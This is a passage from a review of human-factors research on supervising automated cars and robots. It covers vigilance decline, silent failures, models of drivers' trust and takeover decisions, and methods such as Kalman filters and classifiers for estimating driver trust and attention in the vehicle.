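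One explanation for lapses in monitoring is underload, in which a person with too little to do gets bored and stops paying attention. The other is overload, in which constant watching uses up mental resources faster than the person can restore them. If underload were responsible, the busier task should have helped, but people did worse. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, because supervisors need more to do if they are bored but less if they are exhausted.

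However, the task was very different from supervising a real car. Each waiting car was visible for about a third of a second, and participants in the busier condition had to judge 1,200 of them in 40 minutes. The decline may come from overload in that experiment and from boredom on an empty motorway.

Participants may also have learned that hazards were rarer than they first thought. In the practice drive, 10 percent of the waiting cars were dangerous, but in the main drive only about 5 percent were. Someone who notices this should become less ready to press the button, and so will detect fewer hazards even if her eyesight and concentration are as good as before. False alarms also fell over the drive, as we would expect if people were becoming more reluctant to respond.

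Later work points to a real loss of ability. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024), people detected hazards about equally well overall in both modes, but their performance fell further over time when the car was automated. They became worse at telling hazards from harmless events and raised more false alarms, which reluctance to respond cannot explain alone.

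How much of this happens on real roads is uncertain. Cabrall (2016) reviewed driving experiments on vigilance and found that their tasks had little in common with the tasks that produced the classic vigilance decrement. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues used a detection task on the road in four production cars because nobody had yet shown that it could measure vigilance accurately there.

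The vigilance decrement is another possible explanation for the crashes on the Swedish test track, where every participant had been supervising for half an hour when the object appeared. The reminders kept most people's eyes on the road but may not have kept their minds on it. Having a second group meet the object after five minutes could have shown whether supervision time made a difference, although that group would also have had less time to develop trust.

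### From takeover requests to silent failures

The harm from visual secondary tasks probably carries over from takeover requests to silent failures, since it appears in both kinds of experiment. Drivers also tend to check the dashboard in both. In the two seconds after a silent failure in Louw and colleagues' experiment, the share of fixations on the display and steering wheel rose from 19 to 33 percent, even when participants had no arrows to search for. A driver who suspects a problem may therefore look away from the road to check whether the automation is still on.

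Takeover times measured after a request do not apply directly to a driver who gets no request. A request tells the driver that there is a problem and that solving it is her job, so the measured times exclude the two steps that people on the test track found hardest. If we add the average takeover time of 2.5 seconds to the time she needs to notice the cyclist and conclude that the car won't respond, she will be far too late, because she had about 1.3 seconds in total. But it would be too optimistic to assume that she responds as fast as participants who were waiting for a failure.

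Average takeover times can also leave out the drivers who matter most, because someone who never takes over has no takeover time. A study that averages only the drivers who responded could report quick reactions even if a quarter of all drivers crashed. For silent failures, the share of drivers who act in time is a better measure.

Trust may have opposite effects depending on whether the car warns the driver of problems. If it reliably announces every problem, she loses little by trusting it and may take over more calmly, but if it fails without warning, the same trust gives her a reason to wait.

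Studying silent failures takes many participants because a researcher can truly surprise each one only once. Louw and colleagues recorded 360 takeovers from 30 people, but at most 30 of those could have been surprises. If the true crash rate on the test track were 28 percent, measuring it to within 5 percentage points would take about 310 drivers, each supervising for half an hour to provide a single observation.

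## How do people choose between taking over and leaving the vehicle in control?

A supervisor who intervenes has to notice a hazard and then choose to act on it. If we set aside people who take over for unrelated reasons, such as enjoying driving,

chance of intervening = chance of noticing × chance of acting after noticing

Noticing here means seeing the cyclist in time to respond. Judging that the car will not brake is part of the choice.

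Suppose a trusting driver notices half of the hazards that her car will mishandle and acts on 60 percent of those she notices. She intervenes in 30 percent of cases (0.5 × 0.6). A wary driver who notices 90 percent of the hazards and acts on 90 percent of those intervenes in 81 percent.

If a chime made the trusting driver as observant as the wary one, her chance of intervening would rise from 30 percent to only 54 percent (0.9 × 0.6), because she would still expect the car to cope with much of what she sees. If she became as ready to act as the wary driver but kept looking at her phone, it would rise to 45 percent (0.5 × 0.9). Of the 51-point difference between the two drivers, better attention alone would close 24 points, greater readiness to act alone would close 15, and the remaining 12 require both. Trust affects intervention indirectly, through attention, and directly, through the choice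 of whether to take over. The model by Bodala and colleagues includes both effects, but they did not report the size of either.

Counting interventions cannot separate how often drivers notice hazards from how often they act on the ones they notice. A driver who intervenes in 30 percent of hazards may notice half of them and act on 60 percent of those, or notice a third and act on 90 percent. If a chime made the driver notice 90 percent of hazards, the intervention rate would rise to 54 percent in the first case and 81 percent in the second.

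### Trust as a belief that the car will cope

Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, treat the choice as a bet on the car. A person who believes that the car will cope with probability b values leaving it in control at

V = b × (reward if it copes) + (1 − b) × (reward if it fails)

Taking over has a value of 0, and leaving the car in control has a value of V. The chance that the person leaves the car in control is 1 / (1 + e^−V), which is 50 percent when V is 0 and approaches 100 percent as V grows.

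The researchers chose the rewards themselves. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the reward is 3 if the car succeeds and −9 if it fails. If a person believes the car has a 0.9 probability of succeeding, the expected reward, V, is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9, or 1.8.

| Belief that the car will cope | V | Leaves the car in control | Takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.8 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
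| 0.60 | −1.8 | 14% | 86% |

Belief rises with trust along another S-shaped curve, which the researchers estimated separately for each type of event. If a trust rating of 6 out of 7 corresponded to a belief of 0.9 and a rating of 4 to a belief of 0.6, a drop in trust from 6 to 4 would raise the chance of a takeover from 14 to 86 percent.

To estimate these curves, Sheng and colleagues recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant watched an automated car approach a pedestrian, an obstacle in its lane or an oncoming truck in the next lane, and said whether they would take over. They then saw either the car or a human driver handle the event and answered four questions about their trust. Each participant did this nine times, three for each type of event.

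The researchers compared this model with one in which the chance of a takeover depends only on the type of event. The log-likelihood, which is closer to zero when a model gives higher probabilities to what people did, was −359.37 with trust and −446.83 without it. Over 900 decisions, this means the model with trust typically gave a probability of about 67 percent to the choice a participant made, compared with about 61 percent for the model without trust and 50 percent for a coin toss.

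Some of this improvement may come from stable differences between people, since a habitually cautious person probably both gives low trust ratings and takes over often. A fairer comparison would account for each person's own constant tendency to take over.

The chosen rewards also make the predicted takeover rate for the truck implausibly high. The reward is 1 if the car copes with the truck and 0 if it fails, so V can never exceed 1. The model therefore predicts that even someone who is certain the car will cope takes over 27 percent of the time. For a pedestrian, it predicts only 5 percent with the same certainty, although the truck is the easier event. When 22 people later met one truck each in a simulator, none of them took over. If each person had a 27 percent chance of taking over, this result would occur in about one in a thousand such experiments.

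For ethical reasons, none of the videos showed a crash or near-crash, although participants did not know this. Every takeover in the study was therefore unnecessary, and the data do not cover how people choose after seeing the car fail.

The same limitation affects the simulator test. Sheng and colleagues built their model into a route planner using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for choosing actions when part of the current state, in this case trust, is hidden. Eleven participants rode along the route that this planner chose, and eleven took the route from a planner that ignored trust. The planner that considered trust put the truck first and the pedestrian last. The other planner used the same four stretches but swapped the first and last.

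People took over less on the route chosen with trust in mind, and they scored significantly more points. But the car handled everything safely, so people could lose points only by taking over, and anyone who never did would have scored 11 on either route. The higher score therefore reflects fewer takeovers and doesn't show that people made better choices. If the car sometimes failed to stop for pedestrians, a route that built up trust just before the crossing could be the more dangerous one.

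The test is more useful as evidence that trust directly affects the choice. An alarm sounded before each event and a display named the hazard, so participants almost certainly knew about it. Because the researchers also assigned the routes at random, the difference in takeovers suggests that earlier experience with the car changes what people do about a hazard they have noticed. With 22 participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The order of events also determined how long people had been riding when they met the pedestrian, and some may have taken over early because the simulator was still new to them.

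### Thresholds on trust, risk and workload

Jeevanandam and Jain replace probabilities with a fixed rule. In their model, a driver leaves the automation on if at least one of three conditions is true:

- her trust is above her trust threshold
- the risk she perceives is below her risk threshold
- her workload is above her workload threshold

The person takes over only if all three conditions are false. The model has 12 parameters for each person: three thresholds, and three for each of the equations that describe how trust, perceived risk and workload change.

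Suppose a driver's thresholds are 0.4 for trust, 0.6 for risk and 0.8 for workload. In a construction zone her trust falls to 0.35, her perceived risk rises to 0.7 and her workload is 0.5, so she takes over. If her trust had fallen only to 0.45, she would have left the car in control even if she thought a crash was certain, which is hard to believe. The fitting procedure can avoid this by setting the trust threshold so high that a driver's trust never exceeds it, but then trust plays no part in her decisions.

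Sixteen people rode through a simulated city in a Level 3 car and could switch the automation on or off. The simulation paused at junctions so they could rate their trust, their workload and the risk of an accident. Trust crossed its threshold for nine participants, perceived risk for five (two of whom were also among the nine) and workload for one. For the other four, no rating crossed its threshold. Jeevanandam and Jain suggest that workload mattered so little because participants had no secondary task.

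For 13 of the 16 participants, the model correctly predicted, for more than 80 percent of the drive, whether the automation was on. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because people seldom switch, and predicting no change is much easier than predicting when someone will take over. For one participant, the model predicted no change at all and was still right 90 percent of the time.

In a stricter test, the researchers took the seven people the model described best, fitted it to the first half of each drive and used it to predict the second half. Accuracy ranged from 36 to 100 percent and exceeded 80 percent for four people. For one of them, the model predicted all three takeovers in the second half from about five minutes of driving and seven sets of ratings. Another person's workload ratings did not change during the first half, so the model had no basis for predicting how they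 would change later.

Like OPTIMo, the model has no variable for attention. In its equations, a construction zone changes perceived risk whether or not the driver has seen it, so a driver who fails to notice one can appear willing to rely on the car. This may have mattered little in the experiment, where the researchers told participants to pay attention and be ready to take control, but it would matter on a commute.

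### Trust and a competing task

*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) includes both trust and a competing task in one formula. Participants supervised a simulated robot arm on wheels as it collected items from grocery shelves. They also used a mouse to keep the cursor inside a moving ball on a neighbouring screen. They could interrupt the robot at any time and collect the item themselves with a joystick.

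Eleven students completed 60 trials each. The robot succeeded in 96 percent of attempts when its path was clear and 75 percent when an obstacle blocked the direct path. For a blocked path, the researchers estimated that

chance of leaving the robot in control = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.20T + 0.40G − 2.7))

T is trust, which participants rated on an 11-point scale, and G is engagement in the tracking task from 0 to 10, which the researchers inferred from how well people tracked the ball. The formula gives these chances of interrupting the robot:

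| | Engagement 8.5 | Engagement 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust 7** | 11% | 33% |
| **Trust 4** | 18% | 48% |

With a clear path, a separate set of coefficients puts all four chances at about 1 percent.

Lower trust raises the chance of interrupting by 7 percentage points when engagement in the other task is high and by 15 points when it is lower. This difference follows automatically from the S-shaped curve, so although it fits the idea that trust can affect the choice only when a person is watching, it is not independent evidence for it.

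The engagement coefficient also has two possible explanations. A participant absorbed in tracking the ball may not see the arm heading for an obstacle, or she may see it but choose not to interrupt because interrupting always dropped the tracking score below the level needed for points. The researchers treat engagement as a sign of how little attention people gave the robot, but their data do not rule out the second explanation. Causation may run the other way too, because frequent interruptions make people track the ball worse.

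Participants who left the robot alone earned 3 points if it succeeded and lost 4 if it failed, while those who interrupted it earned nothing. With a blocked path, leaving it alone earned 1.25 points on average, so interrupting made sense only if the chance of failure had risen above 3/7, or about 43 percent. Attention was especially valuable because participants had to watch the arm to know when it had.

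Mangalindan and colleagues found that people interrupted the robot 17.3 percent of the time in an earlier study without the tracking task, compared with 9.5 percent in the study with it. A second task may therefore nearly halve interventions, but these figures come from separate studies, and people were not randomly assigned between them. Even a randomized comparison would not separate the task's effect on what people notice from its effect on what they choose.

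The researchers tested their formula indirectly, by letting the robot use it to decide when to ask for help. Five new participants interrupted this robot 16 times in total, compared with 23 times for a robot that always tried to collect the item itself. Their median score was also higher, at 65.75 points instead of 57. But a robot that asks for help more often gives people fewer chances to interrupt it, so the lower count does not show that the formula predicts individual decisions well. *When To Seek Help* (2024), which modelled people's trust as a hidden state in a similar task, also reports that a robot performed better when it accounted for trust.

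It is uncertain how far any of this applies to driving. Injuring a cyclist is more serious than dropping an item, and unlike someone taking over a robot arm, a driver may have to control a moving car within a second or two.

### Decisions that take time

A supervisor may notice a cyclist but still be deciding whether to intervene when it is too late to brake. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic risk uncertainty assessment for driver over-trust and under-trust*, use a drift diffusion model, which describes both what people choose and how long they take. In this model, evidence builds up, with random ups and downs, until it reaches one of two boundaries. The person decides to trust the car at one boundary and not to trust it at the other.

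Four parameters determine the result. The drift rate is the average speed at which evidence moves towards trusting the car. The distance between the boundaries reflects caution, since a wider gap requires more evidence. The starting point reflects any leaning the person has before she considers the situation. The fourth parameter is the time needed to take in the scene and press a button.

High trust could therefore affect a decision in two ways. A driver who has always found her car reliable may start close to the trust boundary, so that a little reassuring evidence is enough for her to leave the car in control. Or she may start neutral but interpret what she sees more favourably, which increases the drift toward that boundary.

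Ding and colleagues showed 30 people 240 videos each. The situations ranged from passing a broken-down car in clear weather to turning left in fog and traffic while pedestrians crossed on red. The simulated car succeeded in 90, 70 or 50 percent of the trials in each block. When each video stopped, participants had six seconds to choose whether to trust the car, and then saw what happened.

In one of the left-turn situations, the fitted model gives these results once everyone has had time to decide:

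| Car's success rate | Person trusts the car | Person trusts it and it fails | Person distrusts it and it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 10% | 1% |
| 70% | 79% | 24% | 15% |
| 50% | 51% | 26% | 24% |

Ding and colleagues call the last two columns the risks of overtrust and undertrust. At 70 percent reliability, for example, the overtrust risk is 0.237, which is the 0.791 chance of trusting the car multiplied by its 0.3 chance of failing. The undertrust risk is 0.146.

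These are really rates of missed and unneeded interventions, and even someone with calibrated trust will sometimes miss a needed intervention or make an unneeded one. Participants gained 10 points for trusting a car that succeeded and lost 10 for trusting one that failed. They gained 5 for distrusting a car that failed and nothing for distrusting one that succeeded. At 70 percent reliability, trusting the car earned 4 points on average and distrusting it earned 1.5. The best strategy was therefore to trust it every time, which would have increased the "overtrust" risk from 24 to 30 percent.

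At 50 percent reliability, distrusting the car was worth 2.5 points on average and trusting it was worth zero, but people still trusted it about half the time. This looks more like genuine overtrust. The comparison is approximate because the car failed more often in harder situations, so its success rate in this situation may have differed from the block's average.

Multiplying the two chances also assumes that people cannot tell in advance whether the car will fail on a given occasion. This is reasonable for videos that end before the outcome. On the road, however, an attentive driver can see whether the car has started to slow down, and her decision to take over should depend on what she sees.

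The model's main advantage is that it accounts for indecision. With the estimates for 70 percent reliability, 57 percent of people would have decided to trust the car within 1.3 seconds, 15 percent would have decided against it, and the rest would still be undecided. An undecided supervisor leaves the car in control by default, so only 15 percent would have intervened by then, compared with 21 percent given unlimited time. These figures are only an illustration, because timing began after participants had watched the whole video.

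The fitted drift diffusion model closely reproduced how long participants took to decide. However, Ding and colleagues compared the model with the same data they had used to fit it, and they fitted it separately to each of the 15 combinations of situation and reliability. The close match therefore shows that drift diffusion can describe such decisions, but not that it can predict them for a new driver or situation. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out situation awareness, and that judging a finished video differs from supervising a moving car.

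Time pressure can also push people towards intervening. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between two actions after a simulated car suggested one of them. The researchers scored each choice using gains and losses that 315 other people had assigned to the possible outcomes. With enough time, participants' scores across all tasks averaged only about 15 percent below the best possible. In the task with the highest stakes, participants chose whether to avoid a possible collision at a junction. When they had to hurry, they tended to avoid it whatever the car suggested.

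This seems to conflict with the test-track crashes, where people left the car in control for too long. The difference may arise because Zhang and colleagues' participants had to press a key for either option, while a supervisor who does nothing has in effect chosen to rely on the car. Experiments that require an answer may therefore underestimate how often people fail to intervene.

Other researchers explain the timing of takeovers without using trust. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) modelled how quickly drivers respond to steering failures of different severity, with and without extra mental demands. Their model predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. In *Threshold versus Accumulator Frameworks of Manual Steering and Automation Takeover Initiation*, Goodridge, Billington and colleagues (2021)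 used silent failures with 50 drivers to test two explanations of when people start to steer. Drivers may wait until the car's error reaches a fixed size, or they may add up the error over time. If the car strays slightly and then stays there, a driver who adds up the error will eventually respond, but one who waits for a fixed size may never do so.

These explanations fit a steering failure, where the car is visibly going wrong, better than the cyclist case, where a driver's expectations can affect her decision more.

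### Separating "did not notice" from "chose not to act"

The four main models differ most in how they treat attention.

| Model | What affects the choice | How it treats attention | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | Trust and type of event | Assumes that people notice the event | Comparison with a model without trust, then routes with 22 new people |
| Jeevanandam and Jain | Trust, perceived risk and workload | Leaves it out | Second half of the drive for 7 of 16 people |
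| Mangalindan and Srivastava | Trust, engagement in another task and difficulty | Infers it from performance on the other task | A robot that used the model, with 5 new people |
| Ding and colleagues | Evidence about the car, initial leaning and caution | Assumes that people have watched the video | Same data as for fitting |

None of these studies can show whether a particular missed intervention happened because the person did not notice the event or because she chose not to act. Sheng and colleagues and Ding and colleagues mostly avoided this question in their experiments by making sure people saw the event. This is useful for studying the choice, but their formulas will overestimate how often a driver looking at her phone will intervene.

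Unneeded interventions can help separate the two explanations. Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell failures from harmless events, from her cutoff, which is how much evidence she needs before acting. If H is the share of failures in which she intervenes and F is the share of harmless events in which she does, then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

cutoff = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

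The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A cutoff of 0 is neutral, and a higher one means that she needs more evidence. Here are three drivers with invented results:

| Driver | Intervenes in failures | Intervenes in harmless events | Sensitivity | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary and watching | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
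| Trusting and watching | 50% | 2% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Wary but looking away 40% of the time | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The second driver, who trusts the vehicle, and the third, who looks away, miss the same number of failures, but the trusting driver makes far fewer unneeded interventions. She has the same sensitivity as the wary first driver and differs only in having a higher cutoff. The driver who looks away has lower sensitivity. Her cutoff also appears higher than the first driver's, although she is just as wary, because she cannot intervene in response to things she doesn't see. Signal detection measures therefore help distinguish inattention from reluctance to act, but some inattention can still look like reluctance.

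*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) links a person's trust in an automatic warning system to her cutoff, the amount of evidence she needs before she responds. Someone who trusts the system needs little further evidence after an alarm, but a lot when the system indicates that all is well. The bigger the gap between these two cutoffs, the more weight she gives to the system. By this reasoning, a driver who trusts her car to warn her should need a lot of evidence to take over when it is silent.

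Greater sensitivity does not always come with faster responses. *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* compared manual, semi-automated and fully automated driving in a sample of young men. The men responded to hazards fastest when driving manually, but were better at telling hazards from harmless events in the semi-automated mode.

Measuring attention and takeovers separately is also useful, but both can change at once. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) found that under higher risk, people trusted a simulated Level 3 car less, monitored more and took over more often. They may have taken over more because they noticed more, because they were more ready to act, or because the higher risk made them cautious regardless of trust. Everyone also drove under low risk first, so practice could have contributed.

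Gaze data narrow down the explanations for a single event, but they cannot show whether a driver noticed the object. Some drivers in the *Automation Expectation Mismatch* experiments, for example, crashed with their eyes on the path. Asking people to report the events they notice could help. Bodala and colleagues did this only in the phase when nobody could intervene. If they had also done it while people could take over, they could have estimated both how often people noticed an event and how often they took over after noticing it, although having to report events might itself make people more watchful.

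Another approach is to play a neutral sound shortly before half of the events, chosen at random, as a signal to look at the road but not as a request to take over. The driver would then almost certainly notice those events. If she intervenes in 60 percent of failures with the sound and 30 percent without it, she probably notices about half of them (0.30/0.60) when nothing prompts her to look. Comparing trusting and wary drivers in the events with the sound would show how trust affects the choice to intervene. The sound would have to come just as often before events that the car handles well, or drivers would learn to treat it as a takeover request.

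## Can a vehicle estimate its driver's trust and attention while driving?

A car that could detect when its driver was distracted or trusted the automation too much could help her before she missed a hazard. Having her rate her trust every few seconds is impractical, so the car has to use signals it can collect without interrupting her, such as where she looks and whether she leaves the automation on. Researchers have built several systems that estimate trust this way, mostly in simulators.

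### Predict, compare, correct

Many of these systems estimate trust in a repeating cycle. The software predicts the driver's current trust from its last estimate and from what has happened since. It then calculates the sensor readings expected at that level of trust, compares them with the actual readings, and corrects the estimate. OPTIMo follows a similar cycle. The Kalman filter, a standard tool in navigation, is a simple version of this method for quantities that change linearly and have bell-shaped errors.

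In 2021 a University of Michigan team published a Kalman filter that estimates drivers' trust. Eighty people each took two drives in a simulated Level 3 car that could not steer around abandoned vehicles, so it warned them to take over. For some participants, the car also gave false alarms or missed obstacles. While the automation was on, participants earned points by finding the letter Q among Os on a touchscreen.

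The filter predicts trust after each event with the equation

T(k+1) = aT(k) + b₁L(k) + b₂F(k) + b₃M(k) + random change

L, F and M are 1 if event k was a correct warning, a false alarm or a missed obstacle, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The filter then uses three readings: the share of time the driver spends looking at the search task, the share of time she leaves the automation on, and her points per second. It assumes each reading is a constant, c, times her trust, plus random error.

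For a single reading y, the correction is

gain = cP / (c²P + R)

new trust = predicted trust + gain × (y − c × predicted trust)

P is the variance of the predicted trust, and R is the variance of the reading's error. The gain is large when the prediction is uncertain and small when the reading is unreliable.

Suppose the filter estimates a driver's trust at 70 out of 100, with a variance of 48. The car then misses an obstacle, which lowers the predicted trust from 70 to 65. Her trust may also have changed for reasons the equation leaves out, so the filter adds 16 to the variance, making it 64. Suppose too that R is 256 and that c is 1, which means a driver whose trust is 65 usually looks at the search task 65 percent of the time. This driver looks at it 85 percent of the time. The gain is 64/(64 + 256), or 0.2, so the filter moves its estimate a fifth of the way from 65 to 85, to 69. The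 variance falls to about 51.

The miss has lowered the estimate by only 1 point because the driver kept looking at the search task. That drop is right if the miss hardly affected her trust. If her trust fell by 5 points and she kept looking because she was absorbed in the search, the filter has counted her interest in the search as trust. Something similar happened with one participant in the Michigan experiment, who reported less trust after a false alarm but then looked at the task more, used the automation more and scored more points, so the estimate went up.

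The filter also treats the errors in its three readings as independent, but the readings tended to rise and fall together because participants could do the search task only while the automation was on. If the other two readings in the example repeated the first, counting them as new evidence would raise the estimate to about 74, which is higher than it was before the miss.

The team fitted the equations to data from 76 participants and tested them on the other four. The typical error was below 10 points for one person and below 20 for the other three. After each event, participants reported only whether their trust had changed slightly or significantly. The researchers chose to count a slight change as 3 points and a significant one as 6, working back from a questionnaire at the end of the drive. An error near 20 could therefore hide three significant drops in trust. The team reports similar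 results when each change counts for fewer points.

A harder problem for real cars is that the filter needs data on which events were misses. In a simulator the experimenter can supply this, but a car that has failed to detect a cyclist has no miss to record. The team suggests that the car could check its earlier readings as it gets closer to an obstacle, or that drivers could report the obstacles it missed, but either might come too late for the driver in the suburb.

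### Adding risk and interventions

In 2024, Hu and colleagues developed a Kalman filter for Level 2 and Level 3 driving that also uses driver interventions. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) lists its inputs as the risk that drivers report, their attention rate, their intervention rate and how much of a secondary task they complete.

Perceived risk can help explain a driver's gaze. A driver who stares at the road in heavy rain may distrust the car, or may trust it as much as usual but think the road is dangerous. A filter that includes perceived risk can attribute some of this watching to the rain. However, drivers have to report the risk themselves, which again causes the interruptions researchers wanted to avoid.

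Intervention rates are also ambiguous because, as with OPTIMo, a driver who does not intervene may be inattentive rather than trusting. The filter's estimates cannot show that trust affects attention or intervention, because both are inputs to the filter.

In *Continuous Trust Estimation Method Based on Kalman Filtering in Human-Machine Co-Driving*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated trust from driving behaviour, and the gap between their estimates and drivers' own ratings shrank over time. The Michigan team saw the same pattern. A filter starts with a rough guess, so its estimates are likely to be worst for a new owner, whose trust may also change the most after a single failure.

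### Limits instead of probabilities

A Kalman filter requires an estimate of how large its errors usually are, and a few minutes of driving provide little data for estimating this for one person. Jeevanandam and Jain instead estimate only the largest possible errors. Their method keeps a set of all the values of trust, perceived risk and workload that are still possible, without ranking them by likelihood. It narrows the set by checking every second whether the automation is on and by using ratings that the driver occasionally gives when the car stops at a junction.

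Suppose a driver's trust is between 0.55 and 0.70 and can change by at most 0.02 per second. After five seconds it could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.80. She then takes over. If her earlier driving suggests that she does this only when her trust is below 0.65, the range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.65. At the next red light she rates her trust at 0.60. If her ratings are accurate to within 0.05, the range is now 0.55 to 0.65.

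If her rating had been 0.80, no value would have fitted both the rating and the takeover. The method treats such a conflict as a sign that its model of the driver is wrong, and refits the model to all the data so far.

The researchers learned each person's cutoffs from the data, allowing at most two per person. Participant 1, for example, was more likely to leave the automation on when trust was above 0.65 and perceived risk was below 0.3. In the same researchers' 2025 threshold model, either condition alone would have been enough.

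Twenty people, with an average age of 24, took the same simulated drive past construction zones as in the 2025 study. The researchers fitted a model to the first part of each person's drive and tested it on the rest. They left out two people who had crashed. They also left out three who had not switched between automated and manual driving during the first part, so the method had no pattern to learn from them. This is a serious gap, because a driver who never takes over may trust the car completely or be asleep, and may be the one whose state the car most needs to estimate.

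The main measure of success was consistency, the percentage of a participant's ratings that fit the method's estimate. A rating fit if the values compatible with it overlapped with the set that the method had already worked out. Consistency was at least 75 percent for 11 people, including four at 100 percent, and only 50 percent for two. The percentages suggest that most people gave just three to five ratings during the test, so 75 percent probably means three out of four.

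A method can easily achieve high consistency by producing very wide sets. If it always answered that trust was somewhere between 0 and 1, it would be 100 percent consistent but useless to the car, so we also have to look at how much of the range of possible values the set covered on average.

| Participant | Consistency | Share of possible values covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.4% |
| 13 | 75% | 2.8% |
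| 4 | 50% | 18.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 38.4% |

Participants 1 and 10 both have perfect consistency, but only participant 1's result is impressive. The set for participant 1 covered 0.4 percent of the possible combinations of trust and perceived risk, equivalent to a range of about 6 points out of 100 on each scale. Participant 4's set was about 43 points wide on each scale and still failed to overlap with half of the ratings.

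Jeevanandam and Jain also used the sets to predict whether the automation would be on up to a minute later. For predictions 60 seconds ahead, the set-based method had an average AUC of 0.82. A particle filter, which tracks a thousand weighted guesses about the driver's state, scored 0.76. A model that received no new evidence about the driver after the first part of the drive scored 0.68. Individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.21 for the set-based method.

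The comparison may be unfair to the particle filter. The researchers set the standard deviation of its random errors equal to the largest error that the set-based method allowed, so about a third of the particle filter's errors were larger than that limit. The predictions also relied on the locations of the construction zones, which a real car would have to get from a map or from other vehicles.

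### Sorting drivers by trust

Other researchers train a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort data into categories. For *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022), Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues recorded students' gaze, heart rate and skin response while they played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car. The students rated their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds, and the researchers counted ratings of 5 or more as trust and lower ratings as distrust. Their best classifier was right 81.6 percent of the time.

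That is only slightly better than ignoring the sensors. Of the 2,229 ratings, 1,745 counted as trust, so a program that always answered "trust" would be right 78.3 percent of the time. The classifier's reported F1 score, which combines the share of its "trust" answers that were correct with the share of trusting moments it found, was 89.1 percent. Always answering "trust" would score 87.8 percent.

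Judging from the published figures, the classifier correctly classified about 96 percent of the trusting moments but only 31 percent of the distrustful ones. A car that used it to warn drivers who seemed trusting would issue warnings about 90 percent of the time. When the researchers used equal numbers of trusting and distrustful ratings, accuracy was 74.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so the signals do contain some information about trust.

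It is less clear whether the classifier would work for a new driver. Ayoub and colleagues trained it on nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested it on every tenth. They do not say whether they kept all of a person's ratings in the same tenth. If they didn't, the classifier may have learned to recognize individuals, such as a student with a fast heartbeat who always gave high ratings.

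Later classifiers use more elaborate signals. *Beyond Empirical Windowing* (Zheng, 2024) describes a neural network that combines speech, facial expressions and physiological data, and learns which parts of a recording matter most for predicting trust. It outperformed several other networks, but the summary gives no accuracy figures. Cao and Zheng report 90 percent accuracy from electrical activity in the brain, and 98.5 percent when they used only the electrodes at the back of the head. Few commuters would wear electrodes, and accuracy this high needs to be tested on people whose data were not used to train the classifier or choose the electrodes.

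A model can also predict trust without measuring the person's body or gaze. In *Toward Informed AV Decision-Making*, Zahedi, Mehrotra and colleagues showed 300 people online videos of a ride on a self-driving scooter that met delivery robots on the pavement. Their dynamic Bayesian network based its predictions on whether the scooter and robot gave way to each other and whether the scooter did what the participant wanted. It correctly predicted trust, divided into six levels, 67 percent of the time. It was right 77 percent of the time for well-being and 95 percent for whether the participant wanted the scooter to give way.

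The last figure may be less impressive if the model received both the scooter's action and whether it matched the person's wishes, because those wishes could then be deduced directly. The researchers knew about the match only because they had asked participants what they wanted. The result for trust is more interesting, since it suggests that a vehicle's actions can help estimate trust even without sensors pointed at the person. But the participants were watching a scooter ride on a screen, with nothing to supervise and no way to take over.

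### What is accurate enough to use?

Nearly all of these systems learn from people's trust ratings, so weaknesses in the ratings affect their estimates too. People also use the scale differently. Jeevanandam and Jain point out that a car can infer little about what a driver will do from a trust level of 0.6 unless it also estimates the level at which she starts to use the automation. Participants were also young, with an average age of 25 in the Michigan experiment and 21 in the one by Ayoub and colleagues, so neither experiment provides much evidence about a 60-year-old who has driven by hand for four decades.

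Misreading gaze is a more basic problem, and a larger sample would not solve it. Suppose half of all drivers trust their cars and, without distractions, trusting drivers look away from the road 60 percent of the time and wary drivers 20 percent. A glance away then raises the probability that a driver is trusting from 50 to 75 percent. Just after a phone buzzes, though, 90 percent of trusting drivers and 75 percent of wary ones might look away, so the same glance raises the probability to only about 55 percent. A filter that doesn't account for the phone would still estimate 75 percent, and boredom can cause the same kind of error.

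One solution would be to estimate trust and attention separately, as in the model by Bodala and colleagues, and to include the secondary task as a cause of inattention. This seems uncommon, since Jeevanandam and Jain list ten earlier estimation systems and none of them estimates attention.

The most usable outputs are where the driver's eyes point and whether the automation is on, because they need the least interpretation. If she has been looking at her phone for four seconds at 50 km/h, she should look up, whether she is trusting, bored or worried about her child. Even tracking her gaze requires a working eye tracker, which Bodala and colleagues did not always have.

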